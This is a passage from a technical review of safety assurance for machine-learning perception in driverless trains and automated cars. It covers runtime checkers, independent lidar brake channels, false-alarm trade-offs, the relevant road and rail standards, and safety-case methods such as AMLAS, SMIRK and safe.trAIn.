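| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 22,728 → 20,460 | 52% → 47% |

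The checker removed almost every false detection but also rejected 10–15% of the correct ones. The detectors had already missed between 17,000 and 21,000 signs. The checker could not catch these because it receives only the signs that the detector reports.

The test images also limit the result. No suitable public collection existed, so the researchers altered a small number of sign pictures and pasted them onto footage from train cabs. Real signs may be dirty, bent or partly hidden in ways that these images don't reproduce. The checker also accepted a few shapes that were not signs because they fit the rules. It is a prototype, and nobody has yet formally verified that its code implements the rules correctly.

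### Running the real detector against a formal model

Rejecting a detected permission signal is harmless because the train waits, but rejecting a detected stop signal is dangerous because the train may pass it. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues, 2024) connects the detector and checker to a formal model of the train and the yard to find such effects.

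The model is written in B, a mathematical language that railway engineers have used for over 25 years to specify and verify software. It describes the signals, track switches, obstacles, train movements and steering system, meaning the software that decides how far the train may move. The group had previously verified that this system is safe if perception is perfect, and had used assumed error rates to estimate the effect of perception mistakes.

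The new demonstrator replaces those assumed rates with the output of a real YOLOv8 detector. At each step, it selects an image that matches the model's state from videos of the yard, runs the detector and, if required, the checker, and passes the result to the model. The model then either moves the train or changes something in the yard, such as a signal.

The researchers also added a safety shield, a component that blocks actions the model classifies as unsafe. Using the known signal locations, it ignores signals reported elsewhere and stops the train if the detector reports no signal where there should be one. The researchers ran 500 simulations for each combination.

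| Safety shield | Signs checked | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs without a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | All | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | None | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | All except stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
| Yes | All | 216.8 | 63.0% |

The perfect safety figure in the first row is worthless in practice because the detector soon reported a stop signal that wasn't there, and the train stopped before reaching a real signal.

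Adding the checker to the shield more than doubled the number of dangerous runs, from 86 to 185 out of 500. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to signals that first permitted movement and then changed back to stop. The detector recognised the stop signal, but the checker rejected it. The shield did not intervene because the detector had already reported a signal at that location, so the train ran past the stop signal. When the researchers exempted stop signals from checking, the share of safe runs returned almost to its previous level, which supports this explanation.

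Each component worked roughly as intended, and the danger came from combining them. A separate test of the checker would have counted the rejected stop signal as a small loss of recall. A better rule would be to stop for an unconfirmed stop signal and require confirmation only before the train moves.

About one run in six was still dangerous with the shield alone, so neither component makes this detector safe enough for service. The shield can detect a missing signal because a map shows where to expect one, but this method cannot work for people stepping onto the track, whose positions cannot be mapped in advance. The simulation also selected a new image at random for each step, so it did not reproduce errors that persist as a train approaches a signal.

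### Checking for unfamiliar input

A monitor can also check whether a detector's input differs from its training data, which is known as out-of-distribution detection. It might raise an alarm in a snowstorm if the detector was trained only on data from dry weather. Unlike the sign checker, it can react even if the detector reports nothing.

However, unfamiliar data does not always cause errors, and errors also occur on familiar data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that good results at recognising unfamiliar data can give a false impression of safety. Suppose 500 of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, and the perception module makes errors on 100 of them and on 200 of the familiar images. A monitor that recognises unfamiliar images perfectly would catch only 100 of the 300 errors and raise 400 needless alarms. Guérin and colleagues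 recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they discard.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) treats three kinds of monitoring as complementary, using runway detection for landing aircraft as an example. The first checks whether the system is within its stated operating conditions, the second looks for unfamiliar data, and the third looks for signs of model error. The *TRIM* monitor for missed objects is of the third kind.

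A model-error monitor can also look for implausible changes over time, such as a class that switches back and forth or an object that suddenly disappears. The class changes in Tempe are an obvious example. But the monitor has nothing to compare if the detector never reports the object. Dario and colleagues also note that most unfamiliar-data monitors are designed for image classification and very few for object detection.

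### A simple independent brake channel

A channel that checks the road independently of the main detector can find objects that the detector misses. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a channel, which uses lidar and a conventional geometric algorithm to separate points on the ground from points on obstacles. The algorithm involves no learning and does not classify the obstacles. If the channel finds an obstacle in the car's path that the main system has not reported, it brakes the car.

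What this algorithm can detect can be calculated from the geometry of the laser beams. A simplified version of the rule is that the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least ax + b, where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Taller obstacles are therefore certain to be detected from further away. The highest safe speed is the fastest at which the car can stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

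In the paper's example, the obstacle is the rear of a car, 0.75 m high, the delay is 0.01 s and the deceleration is 7.5 m/s². The safe speed is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), with a stopping distance of about 21 m. The 0.01 s delay is very optimistic, because the worst measured computing times of the channel's two parts add up to 0.048 s and the brakes also need time to build up pressure. With a total delay of 0.5 s and the legal minimum deceleration of 5.76 m/s², the safe speed falls to 47 km/h.

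Bansal and colleagues checked the algorithm on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. After inspecting these by hand, the researchers attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes, leaving no real misses. The same obstacles appear in many successive frames, so this result is weaker evidence than 7,565 separate encounters would be. In simulations below the safe speed, the channel prevented collisions as reliably as braking from the start.

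The guarantee applies only to obstacles that are stationary or moving away, so it excludes a pedestrian who walks into the car's path. It also depends on the lidar working correctly, and fog shortens the lidar's range. The channel checks only whether the main system has detected an object, not whether the planner reacts sensibly. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly. This design would probably not have braked for her as long as she was on the object list.

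For trains, range is the main problem. The simulated lidar had a maximum range of 100 m. With the brake delay of 3.5 s and deceleration of 1.3 m/s² in the European Railway Agency's example, a train that could use the full range could safely travel at only about 44 km/h. That might be fast enough for a shunting yard but not for a main line.

### The case for a core without learned components

These designs keep neural networks outside a small core that makes the final safety decisions. Engineers can analyse the core completely, calculate the effect of changing a sensor or brake, and retrain the network without repeating the proof. The core also shares no training data with the network. Proving even simple properties of a neural network can require an impractical amount of computing, and the networks used for vision are very large.

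The main objection to a simple core is that it can't do the same job as a neural network. Dario and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward alternative to neural networks for complex computer vision tasks. The KI-LOK team could write rules for two semicircles, but nobody has comparable rules for a child in a costume. A lidar algorithm can find a solid object at 20 m, but it can't read a signal or find a person at the stopping distance of a fast train.

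Bansal and colleagues answer part of this objection by narrowing the task to locating objects, since a car can avoid hitting an object without knowing what it is. This works well for a car at moderate speed facing a large stationary obstacle, but it doesn't help a train that has to distinguish a person at the edge of the track from a post.

Another approach, certified control, requires the controller to supply evidence that the way is clear. Roßbach and Leuschel give "there are no objects on the track for 100m" as an example of a rule that a monitor could enforce. If the controller can't supply a valid certificate, the train brakes. A detector that overlooks a fallen tree would then be less dangerous, because the sensor data should not support the claim of a clear track. However, rain, tall grass or a gap in the lidar data could also prevent a valid certificate, so the train might often stop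 without cause.

A core with limited abilities is therefore still useful if engineers state its limits and do not treat it as a complete substitute for the detector. At low speeds, much of the safety argument can depend on the core. At high speeds on an open railway, most of the argument has to depend on the learned component, whose error rate remains critical.

### False alarms and needless emergency braking

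When hazards are rare, even a monitor with a very low false alarm rate can cause far more needless stops than necessary ones. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it gives a false alarm once in a million checks, it triggers a needless emergency stop about every 28 hours. If the monitor has to stop the train for a real obstacle once in 1,000 hours, there are about 36 needless stops for each necessary one.

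Whether this is acceptable depends on the cost of each error. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, C_m the harm from ignoring a real hazard and C_f the harm from braking needlessly. Braking causes less harm on average if

p > C_f/(C_f + C_m).

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as harmful as a needless stop, the vehicle should brake even when the alarm has only a 0.1% chance of being real. On that basis, 36 needless stops per hazard are well justified. But a fleet of 1,000 such trains would make about 36 needless stops every hour, and few operators would tolerate that. Emergency braking can injure standing passengers, and on the road it can cause a rear-end collision. Uber suppressed emergency braking in its test cars for fear of false alarms.

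*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group behind the lidar brake channel, shows that the channel can stop the car unnecessarily. In one test, the main system failed to detect an obstacle in the next lane, where it was not in the car's way. The car completed all ten runs without the channel but only one with it, because the channel treated the obstacle as dangerous and braked to a stop. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in every run without the channel and in none with it.

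To reduce needless braking, the researchers let the brake channel use the main system's learned lane detection. When an obstacle was in the next lane, the car then released the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop, and it completed seven of ten runs. In a separate test, with a planner that could respond to warnings from the safety layer, the car found a way past an obstacle in its own lane in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers ran all these tests in simulation, and the lane-detection tests had no other traffic, so the results do not show how often the channel would brake needlessly on a real road.

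Bansal and colleagues allow a learned output into the brake channel only if it neither depends on the obstacle detector's output nor feeds into it. They show that this preserves the original guarantee when only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails at the same time, the risk is higher than with the original channel, but no higher than without a channel. In their test system, both functions use the same camera and lidar data, so low sun or a misaligned sensor could affect both at once. The main system might then miss a stopped car, and the brake channel might place that car in the next lane and release the accelerator without braking.

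## What road and rail standards require

Standards for safety-critical software assume that people wrote the program and that other people can read and check it. A trained network is a fairly short program that uses millions of numbers set by a training algorithm. Nobody can tell by reading those numbers what the network will do when a person stands on the track.

### Why software assurance does not fit a trained network

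In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) compared neural networks against the requirements of DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, and found three problems. Thomas and Conrad apply the same three problems to trains, because the railway software standard EN 50716 and the automotive standard ISO 26262 have comparable requirements.

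**Traceability** requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code to a requirement. They could do this for the KI-LOK sign checker, because its rule that a sign may deviate by up to 18° from the expected angle corresponds to a comparison in the program. They could not do it for the detector that finds the signs, because nobody can identify which weights implement "recognise a stop signal".

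Testers must show that their tests cover every requirement and run every part of the code, because code that no test reaches may contain an unintended function. A neural network performs essentially the same multiplications and additions for every image, so code coverage reveals very little about it. Dmitriev and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single random input reached 100% code coverage. An untrained network with random weights could also reach 100%, even though it could not detect anything.

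During verification, reviewers check that the detailed requirements are accurate and consistent. If a train must brake for people on the track and ignore people on platforms, a reviewer may notice that the rules don't cover someone leaning over the platform edge. A network trained on images of both groups will respond to that person somehow, but the reviewer can't find out how by reading its weights. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that tests on sample data can replace part of the review, much as simulation does for software developed from models.

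Developers might try to avoid these problems by treating the weights as configuration data, like a table of speed limits. DO-178C would then require them to verify all behaviour resulting from the data, which Dmitriev and colleagues consider impossible for a large network.

A network can comply with the aviation software standard DO-178C at one of its five levels, which run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. It can meet every objective for level D if the developers finish training before the software goes into use and treat the trained model as the detailed design. Level D does not require developers to trace or review detailed requirements, so the difficulty of doing this for a network does not prevent approval. But level D is not strict enough for obstacle detection, where a failure can kill. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning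 Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines whether safeguards in the surrounding architecture could allow a network to comply at level C.

Thomas and Conrad expect that careful training and testing could bring a single network to "basic integrity", the railway class below SIL 1, or perhaps to an initial SIL. For anything higher, they too rely on the architecture, which would need redundancy, monitoring or plausibility checks around the network. To improve traceability, they propose using explainability methods to identify which parts of a network contribute to each required behaviour.

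That proposal has a weakness. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the train manufacturer Alstom, warns that explanations generated after training only represent a model's reasoning and may represent it badly. An explanation that highlights a person's outline does not prove that the network relied on the outline.

### How four road standards divide the work

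Carmakers use several standards together because a perception module can cause harm in different ways.

| Standard | Subject | Example in a perception module |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electronics and software | A memory fault deletes an object from the list |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a working camera |
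| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors of AI elements | The training data contain too few wheelchair users |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for the whole autonomous system | The argument overlooks what happens when outputs arrive late |

The standards cover overlapping subjects. For example, missing training data can cause a camera system to fail in low sun. Not every AI component needs all the standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates a battery's charge, because the system has no complex sensors. A camera-based detector also needs ISO 21448.

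Under ISO 26262, engineers derive requirements for the system, its hardware and its software from the vehicle's safety goals. The carmaker and supplier agree in writing who is responsible for what. If a supplier develops a component without knowing which vehicle will use it, the supplier records its assumptions about the vehicle, and the carmaker has to check them. For example, a detector's supplier might assume that the tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses for up to nine frames in a row.

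ISO 21448 adds an analysis that runs from cause to effect. Engineers look for conditions, such as low sun, that could trigger a wrong output, then work out whether that output could make the car behave dangerously. They must also set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk and targets for validation.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies both kinds of analysis to the AI component. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), it addresses undesired vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists defining the component's boundaries and interfaces as a step in its life cycle.

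According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers derive the component's requirements first from its intended function and the safety requirements allocated to it. They then use a definition of its possible inputs, the safety properties it needs, the results of safety analyses and any insufficiencies found in operation.

For the car that needs about 31 m to stop from 50 km/h, the system requirement might be to stop for any pedestrian on the road. The developers could turn this into a minimum detection distance and a maximum number of consecutive misses for the detector. They would add children, wheelchair users and wet roads at night to the definition of inputs. If test drives then showed that the detector often misses people carrying umbrellas, the developers would have to add a requirement, retrain the network or lower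 the car's speed in rain. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* describes this kind of repeated feedback between the AI component and the safety concept of the surrounding system.

UL 4600 is a US standard for evaluating autonomous products. Developers who use it write a safety case that covers the operational design domain (ODD) and the hazards of each function from sensing to actuation, and shows how the design controls those hazards. The safety case can include evidence produced under the ISO standards. A component requirement therefore appears in the safety case as part of an argument, with the assumptions that connect it to the rest of the vehicle.

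### A process without a pass mark

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out a process but does not require a particular detection rate. One developer could follow it with a detector that finds 95% of pedestrians in single frames, and another with one that finds 99.9%, if each can show why its rate is good enough for its vehicle. A single required rate would make little sense because the rate a car needs depends on its speed, tracker and other sensors.

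Someone has to derive acceptable error rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk of each vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that developers have already done this, and argues that the assumption is wrong for level 3 systems. The ISCaP template of Salay and colleagues is one attempt at the calculation, but its result for the stopped car changed 700-fold depending on the assumption about persistent misses, so two teams could follow ISO/PAS 8800 correctly and still reach very different requirements.

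ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses to publish guidance before a full international standard exists. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved it to stage 90.92, which means it is to be revised. The general AI standards are also incomplete. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on functional safety and AI, as an interim guide while ISO and its partner organisation IEC develop the more detailed TS 22440.

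### Legal requirements for automated cars

Manufacturers follow these standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them. International vehicle rules are binding in the countries that apply them, and they can set fixed values for narrow functions. UN Regulation No 157 covers automated lane keeping at level 3. For a system that drives at up to 60 km/h, it requires a forward detection range of at least 46 m. That is about the distance a car needs to stop from 60 km/h with a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 3.7 m/s². A detector can meet this range requirement and still miss people within the 46 m.

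A fixed range is harder to justify for a car that drives itself through a whole city. For fully automated vehicles, Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 therefore requires the manufacturer to present a safety concept and a safety management system, which the authorities audit alongside vehicle tests. It gives an indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation for the vehicle and leaves the manufacturer to derive requirements for the detector. The UN forum for vehicle regulations set a mid-2026 target for a broader regulation on automated driving systems. Its 2024 preparatory guidelines combine a safety case, audits, tests and monitoring in service.

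The EU AI Act affects cars and trains indirectly. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues place many railway applications in its high-risk category, which has strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. But most of those requirements do not apply directly to products covered by the EU's vehicle approval laws or its railway interoperability directive. The European Commission must instead take them into account when it adopts new rules for AI safety components under those laws. Train manufacturers will therefore encounter the requirements mainly through future railway specifications, and the existing authorisation process remains in place.

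### The railway standards

EN 50126 divides the life of a railway system into twelve phases, from concept to decommissioning. Engineers analyse the risks in the third phase, specify requirements for the whole system in the fourth and divide them among subsystems in the fifth. In this phase, engineers working on a driverless train decide how much of the task to assign to the detector and how much to speed limits, fences or a remote operator. The AutomatedTrain project went as far as the fifth phase.

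A related standard, EN 50129, governs the safety case for electronic signalling systems. The supplier of a component lists the conditions under which its safety claim holds, and the company that installs it must either meet them or pass them on to the operator. A condition might limit a detector to trains running at up to 40 km/h or require staff to clean its camera every day. These conditions give railway engineers a formal way to pass on assumptions about perception, but only those the supplier has recognised.

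The railway software standard EN 50716, published in 2023, discusses AI in Annex C, an informative annex that developers do not have to follow. Thomas and Conrad note that the standard gives no guidance on when developers may use AI or how to implement and certify it. Developers can still apply EN 50716 to the conventional software around a neural network, including the tracker and the converter that turns a signal reading into permission to proceed.

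Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say that railways currently use AI only in functions that are not safety-critical. They also argue that the 80–99% accuracy of typical models falls short of the rates required for a SIL. These figures are not directly comparable, because accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right, while a SIL corresponds to a rate of failures per hour.

Boucault and colleagues, of the French railway safety authority, point out that authorities authorise whole vehicles or fixed installations, never a learned component by itself. The applicant has to describe the component's inputs and outputs and how the train uses those outputs. A certificate for a detector could support the application but not replace this description.

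Trains already receive authorisation for a particular area of use, which specifies the networks they are technically compatible with. Boucault and colleagues suggest extending the area of use to include conditions for the learned component, such as maximum speed, light and weather. The applicant would have to guarantee that the train stays within those conditions.

### Three ways to accept a risk

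A company that makes a significant change to an EU railway must follow the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, set out in Regulation (EU) No 402/2013. The company identifies the hazards and can choose a different way to evaluate each one. For a driverless train, it might rely on existing standards for the doors and estimate the risk of undetected obstacles separately. An independent body then assesses the work.

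If a company controls a hazard by following a code of practice, the remaining risk counts as acceptable without a calculation. The code must be relevant to the hazard and widely recognised in the railway sector, or the company must justify it to the assessment body. No such code yet exists for safety-critical machine learning. Following EN 50716 would control coding errors in obstacle detection, but it would not show that the network detects a person lying between the rails.

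The company can also compare the new system with a reference system, which is one whose safety has been proven in use. The two must have similar functions and interfaces and operate under similar conditions. If an engineer applied a driverless metro's accident rate to an open regional line, they would be crediting the new detector with protection that the metro's fences, tunnels and platform doors provide.

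Trains with human drivers run on comparable lines and meet the same obstacles, but estimates of how well drivers perform still differ too widely to provide an agreed reference.

In **explicit risk estimation**, the company estimates how often a hazard occurs and how severe its consequences are, then derives a safety requirement. This is the most workable method for open-track obstacle detection, and the one safe.trAIn used, but it depends on obstacle frequencies, which are uncertain. The regulation's harmonised design targets for failures of technical systems are rates per operating hour, so they can't be applied to a detector without those frequencies.

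Under the common safety method, the company decides whether a change is significant, considering factors such as novelty, complexity, the consequences of failure and how easily it can reverse the change. A retrained network with the same input and output formats could look like a minor software update, even if it misses different obstacles than the old one did. Boucault and colleagues leave open whether the existing process for modifications is enough and whether a learned component needs periodic recertification.

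### Britain's plans for AI on the railway

The British railway regulator intends to keep its general framework and explain how it applies to AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026), dated 29 May, rules out new technology-specific rules. It contains six actions, of which two deal directly with safety guidance:

- The regulator will publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a chapter on the health and safety risks of digital systems in the second quarter of the 2026/27 financial year, meaning July to September 2026.
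- It will update its guidance on Britain's main railway safety regulations and on the common safety method between October and December 2026.

In a November tender notice, *Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development* (2025), the Office of Rail and Road sought consultants to help write a digital safety strategy and a strategic risk chapter. Its *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI* (2026) promised publication by the end of September. The regulator's recent headlines, listed beside its *ORR announces lower investment fees for third parties and investors*, run from mid-August to 1 October 2026 and include no announcement of either document. The lack of an announcement suggests a delay, but the regulator could have published them without a press notice.

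The planned risk chapter will stress that companies must understand how digital systems affect their operations. The strategy also calls for closer cooperation between manufacturers and operators. Both points matter for learned perception, because a manufacturer may know a detector's weaknesses while only the operator knows how often people trespass on a particular line. A review of the safety regulations also found that companies knew little about existing standards and guidance.

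The rest of the plan has little to do with obstacle detection. One action concerns using AI to prepare and assess applications for train authorisation, and the plan's priority industry trials cover asset management, timetables and network operations. Developers of driverless trains will therefore learn more from the updated guidance than from these trials, if the guidance explains what evidence an assessor should accept for a trained network.

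### Should railways borrow automotive standards?

Railways could write their own AI standard or adapt the automotive ones. A practical reason to adapt them is that they already exist. A neural network that detects people in camera images also has similar weaknesses in a train and in a car, such as gaps in the training data and sensitivity to poor light. Thomas and Conrad expect railways to adapt methods from the automotive and aviation industries in the coming years. The common safety method allows a company to use a code of practice from outside the rail sector if it can justify the code to its assessment body.

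Railways have already borrowed the idea of an operational design domain (ODD). Lefebvre Renard and colleagues cite a 2025 German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, which describes how to define and maintain an ODD for AI in rail. They argue that all railway AI would benefit from experience with automated cars. In their example, a network that inspects photographs of welds, the part may be rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to 5 mm, and both limits are easy to check. An ODD for an open railway needs limits on fog, snow and vegetation, which a train can't measure as easily. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues also warn that changing an ODD after retraining is slow and expensive.

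Risk ratings, such as the ASIL in ISO 26262, transfer from road to rail less well than the working methods do. Suppose a GoA4 train runs 5,000 hours a year and meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours. A computer fault that hides the obstacle could kill, so severity gets the highest rating, and there is no driver to intervene, so controllability gets the worst. Because the situation arises only a few times a year, the result is ASIL B, the second lowest of the four classes. A railway engineer would need a SIL or a failure probability, and no official table converts an ASIL into either.

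Automotive standards also assume a mass-produced vehicle that can steer and can stop within a couple of hundred metres. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to series-production road vehicles, and it assumes an agreed level of acceptable risk that developers have already divided among components. Railways have not agreed on such a level for obstacle detection. If they adopted the document unchanged, developers would have detailed instructions for testing a neural network but no agreed risk level for it to meet.

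Railway engineers have reason to adapt the road standards selectively. The methods for specifying training data, analysing insufficiencies and feeding results back to the system design apply to both trains and road vehicles. Engineers can use them within EN 50126, starting in the phase where they divide requirements among subsystems. They would still have to set targets, detection distances and operating limits from the stopping distances and obstacle frequencies of their own lines.

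## Safety cases for learned perception components

Road and rail standards leave it to developers to show that a trained network is good enough for its vehicle. Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from the University of York, structures this part of the safety case. Its six stages run alongside the development of a machine-learning component, and each produces one part of the argument and the evidence for it.

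### The six stages of AMLAS

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains the AMLAS method using a stop-sign detector. Developers write the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until each has evidence, such as a test report. AMLAS supplies a pattern for each stage, with blanks for project details.

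| Stage | What developers argue | Stop sign example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements the vehicle places on it | Detect a stop sign within 80 m in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements on the network capture those safety requirements | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | Remove German signs from images meant for a British car |
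| 4. Learning | The model and training method suit the task | Start from a network used in an autonomous truck |
| 5. Verification | The network meets its requirements on data that its developers have not used | Find the density of fog at which precision falls below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | The installed network still meets the vehicle's requirements | Repeat the tests on the car's own computer |

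The 95% in the first row depends on the rest of the vehicle. Engineers decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparing the car with a careful human driver, and estimate how many signs the car will pass. These two numbers give the permitted probability of missing a sign. The camera records each sign in many frames, so the number of frames the detector may miss depends on how the decision component combines results across frames. Paterson and colleagues describe these steps but do not work through the figures.

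AMLAS takes the outcome of this analysis as given. Its pattern for the first stage explicitly assumes that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements. If engineers later change the decision component, the 95% requirement may no longer be enough, even though the network still meets it.

The second stage can also lose information. The vehicle's requirements limit missed signs and false detections, and cap position errors at 1.2 m. In the example, a single score, mean average precision, has to cover all three, although it measures how well boxes match in the image. Suppose the car estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size. A box 10% too small in both directions overlaps the true box by 81%, which counts as correct at the common threshold of 50%. At 80 m, the car would place the sign about 9 m too far away. Paterson and colleagues require developers to justify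 the threshold by comparing it with real distances, which should reveal this problem.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a small task

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. They published its code, data and safety case. SMIRK is a level 1 system because it assists the driver only by braking.

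The team chose a very narrow ODD to be able to complete the safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with clear lane markings, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. SMIRK does not have to recognise people sitting or lying on the road.

A radar first detects an object and calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If this is less than 4 s, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. At 70 km/h, the car covers 78 m in 4 s, which fits the 80 m range in most of the requirements on the network:

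| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% for pedestrians within 80 m |
| Missed pedestrians | At most 7% within 50 m |
| False detections | At most 0.1% per image within 80 m |
| Sequences of five images | In 99% of them, no pedestrian within 80 m missed more than once |
| Position | Within 50 cm of the true position |
| Speed | At least ten images per second |

The requirement on sequences is stricter than the 7% limit on misses. If misses were independent, a 7% miss rate would lead to two or more misses in about 4% of sequences, four times the permitted share. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to meet the requirement. The requirement also exposes persistent misses, which an average over single frames can hide, as the stopped-car example for ISCaP showed. A network that never detected 7% of pedestrians would fail in 7% of sequences.

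These requirements apply only to objects the radar has reported. If the radar missed every pedestrian, SMIRK would never brake, but the network would still meet all its requirements. Only the safety case for the whole car can cover this hazard.

When SMIRK's detector finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data. This network, an autoencoder, learned from the detector's training images to compress an image to 1,024 numbers and reconstruct it, so it should reconstruct similar images more accurately than unfamiliar ones. If the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK rejects the detection and does not brake. Rules then remove implausible results, such as flying pedestrians.

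The decision not to brake for an unfamiliar image follows from the hazard analysis. Borg and colleagues consider a missed pedestrian more severe than needless braking, but a driver can still brake for the pedestrian and cannot counteract sudden emergency braking. This reasoning assumes an attentive driver. A driverless train would need to brake for an unfamiliar image, because nobody aboard could take over. Engineers who reuse the check in such a train therefore need a new argument for what happens after it rejects an image.

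Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images contain. If it wrongly rejects a pedestrian 60 m away, it will not brake for that person as the car approaches. The narrow ODD also simplifies the check, because with two people on the road the software would need to keep track of which one it had rejected. SMIRK switches the check off for objects closer than 10 m because its results for close-up images were highly unreliable.

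**Data and tests.** The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight pedestrian figures and 100 scenes with five geometric shapes. The detector was trained on three adult figures and a few images of cylinders, as examples of objects to ignore. A child, a construction worker and a woman in business clothes appeared only in the final verification data. Engineers from a company that had not trained the network verified it. This separation makes the test more demanding, but eight figures from one simulator cannot represent the variety of real people.

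The objects that SMIRK should ignore are even less realistic. The simulated data uses only cubes and pyramids to represent the animals, traffic cones and debris that a detector might mistake for a person. Borg and colleagues report as one of their main lessons that training on simulated data particularly limits the validity of the examples without a pedestrian.

They also found that detection scores are easy to misread. In one image, the network drew a box around part of a pedestrian. The box's overlap with the labelled box was only 30%, so it counted as a false detection, although braking would have been correct. The team therefore also tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes, and repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to speeds, distances and other values.

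The 25 pedestrian scenarios were chosen from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, would occur at least once. This is an efficient way to find failures that depend on one or two conditions, but it can miss a failure that occurs only when a child runs straight across the road far ahead of a fast car, a combination that none of the 25 contains.

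Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the learned component is sufficient within this ODD, but they warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case already has 34 items of evidence and argument. A car for public roads would need a much larger one, because there would be more kinds of road users and far more combinations to test.

### The 22 safety concerns of safe.trAIn

The German safe.trAIn project, which ran from 2022 to 2024, developed an example safety case for obstacle detection on a driverless regional train. The project used a list of known weaknesses of AI to decide what evidence the case needed. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes the method in four steps. Engineers select the concerns relevant to their system, divide each into specific goals, write requirements that are clearly either met or not met, and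 collect evidence to check them.

One of their examples is inaccurate labels for a network that marks the track in camera images. One person may label only the metal rails, while another labels the whole track. The goals are to have a reliable labelling process, to measure how label errors affect the network, and to find and correct bad labels automatically. For the second goal, engineers train the same type of network once with accurate labels and once with altered ones, then compare their performance P on a separate test set:

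|P_accurate − P_altered| ≤ ε.

Safety, AI and railway experts have to agree on the limit ε. Schnitzer and colleagues give no value for it, because the right limit depends on the application.

A poorly chosen measure can make such a requirement almost meaningless. The example uses intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true track divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the camera sees a straight, level track from 10 m ahead. The part beyond 100 m makes up only about 1% of the track's pixels, because both its width and height in the image shrink with distance. A network that misses all the track beyond 100 m could therefore score 0.99. A train travelling at 160 km/h needs more than 900 m to stop, so engineers would need a separate requirement for distant track.

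*Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) assigns the concerns to stages of development and reports which ones the project could address.

| Stage or status | Concerns | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Inadequate specification of the ODD | Structured process for defining and maintaining the ODD |
| Data preparation | Discriminatory bias; inaccurate labels; insufficient representation; inappropriate splitting of data | Data quality measures, partly judged by experts |
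| Throughout the data and network development | Inadequate performance planning; insufficient documentation; untrustworthy data source; missing data understanding; poor design choices | Reviews and documentation |
| Training and verification | Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves, performance analysis, explanations and robustness tests |
| Software integration | Integration issues | Established practices for safety-critical software |
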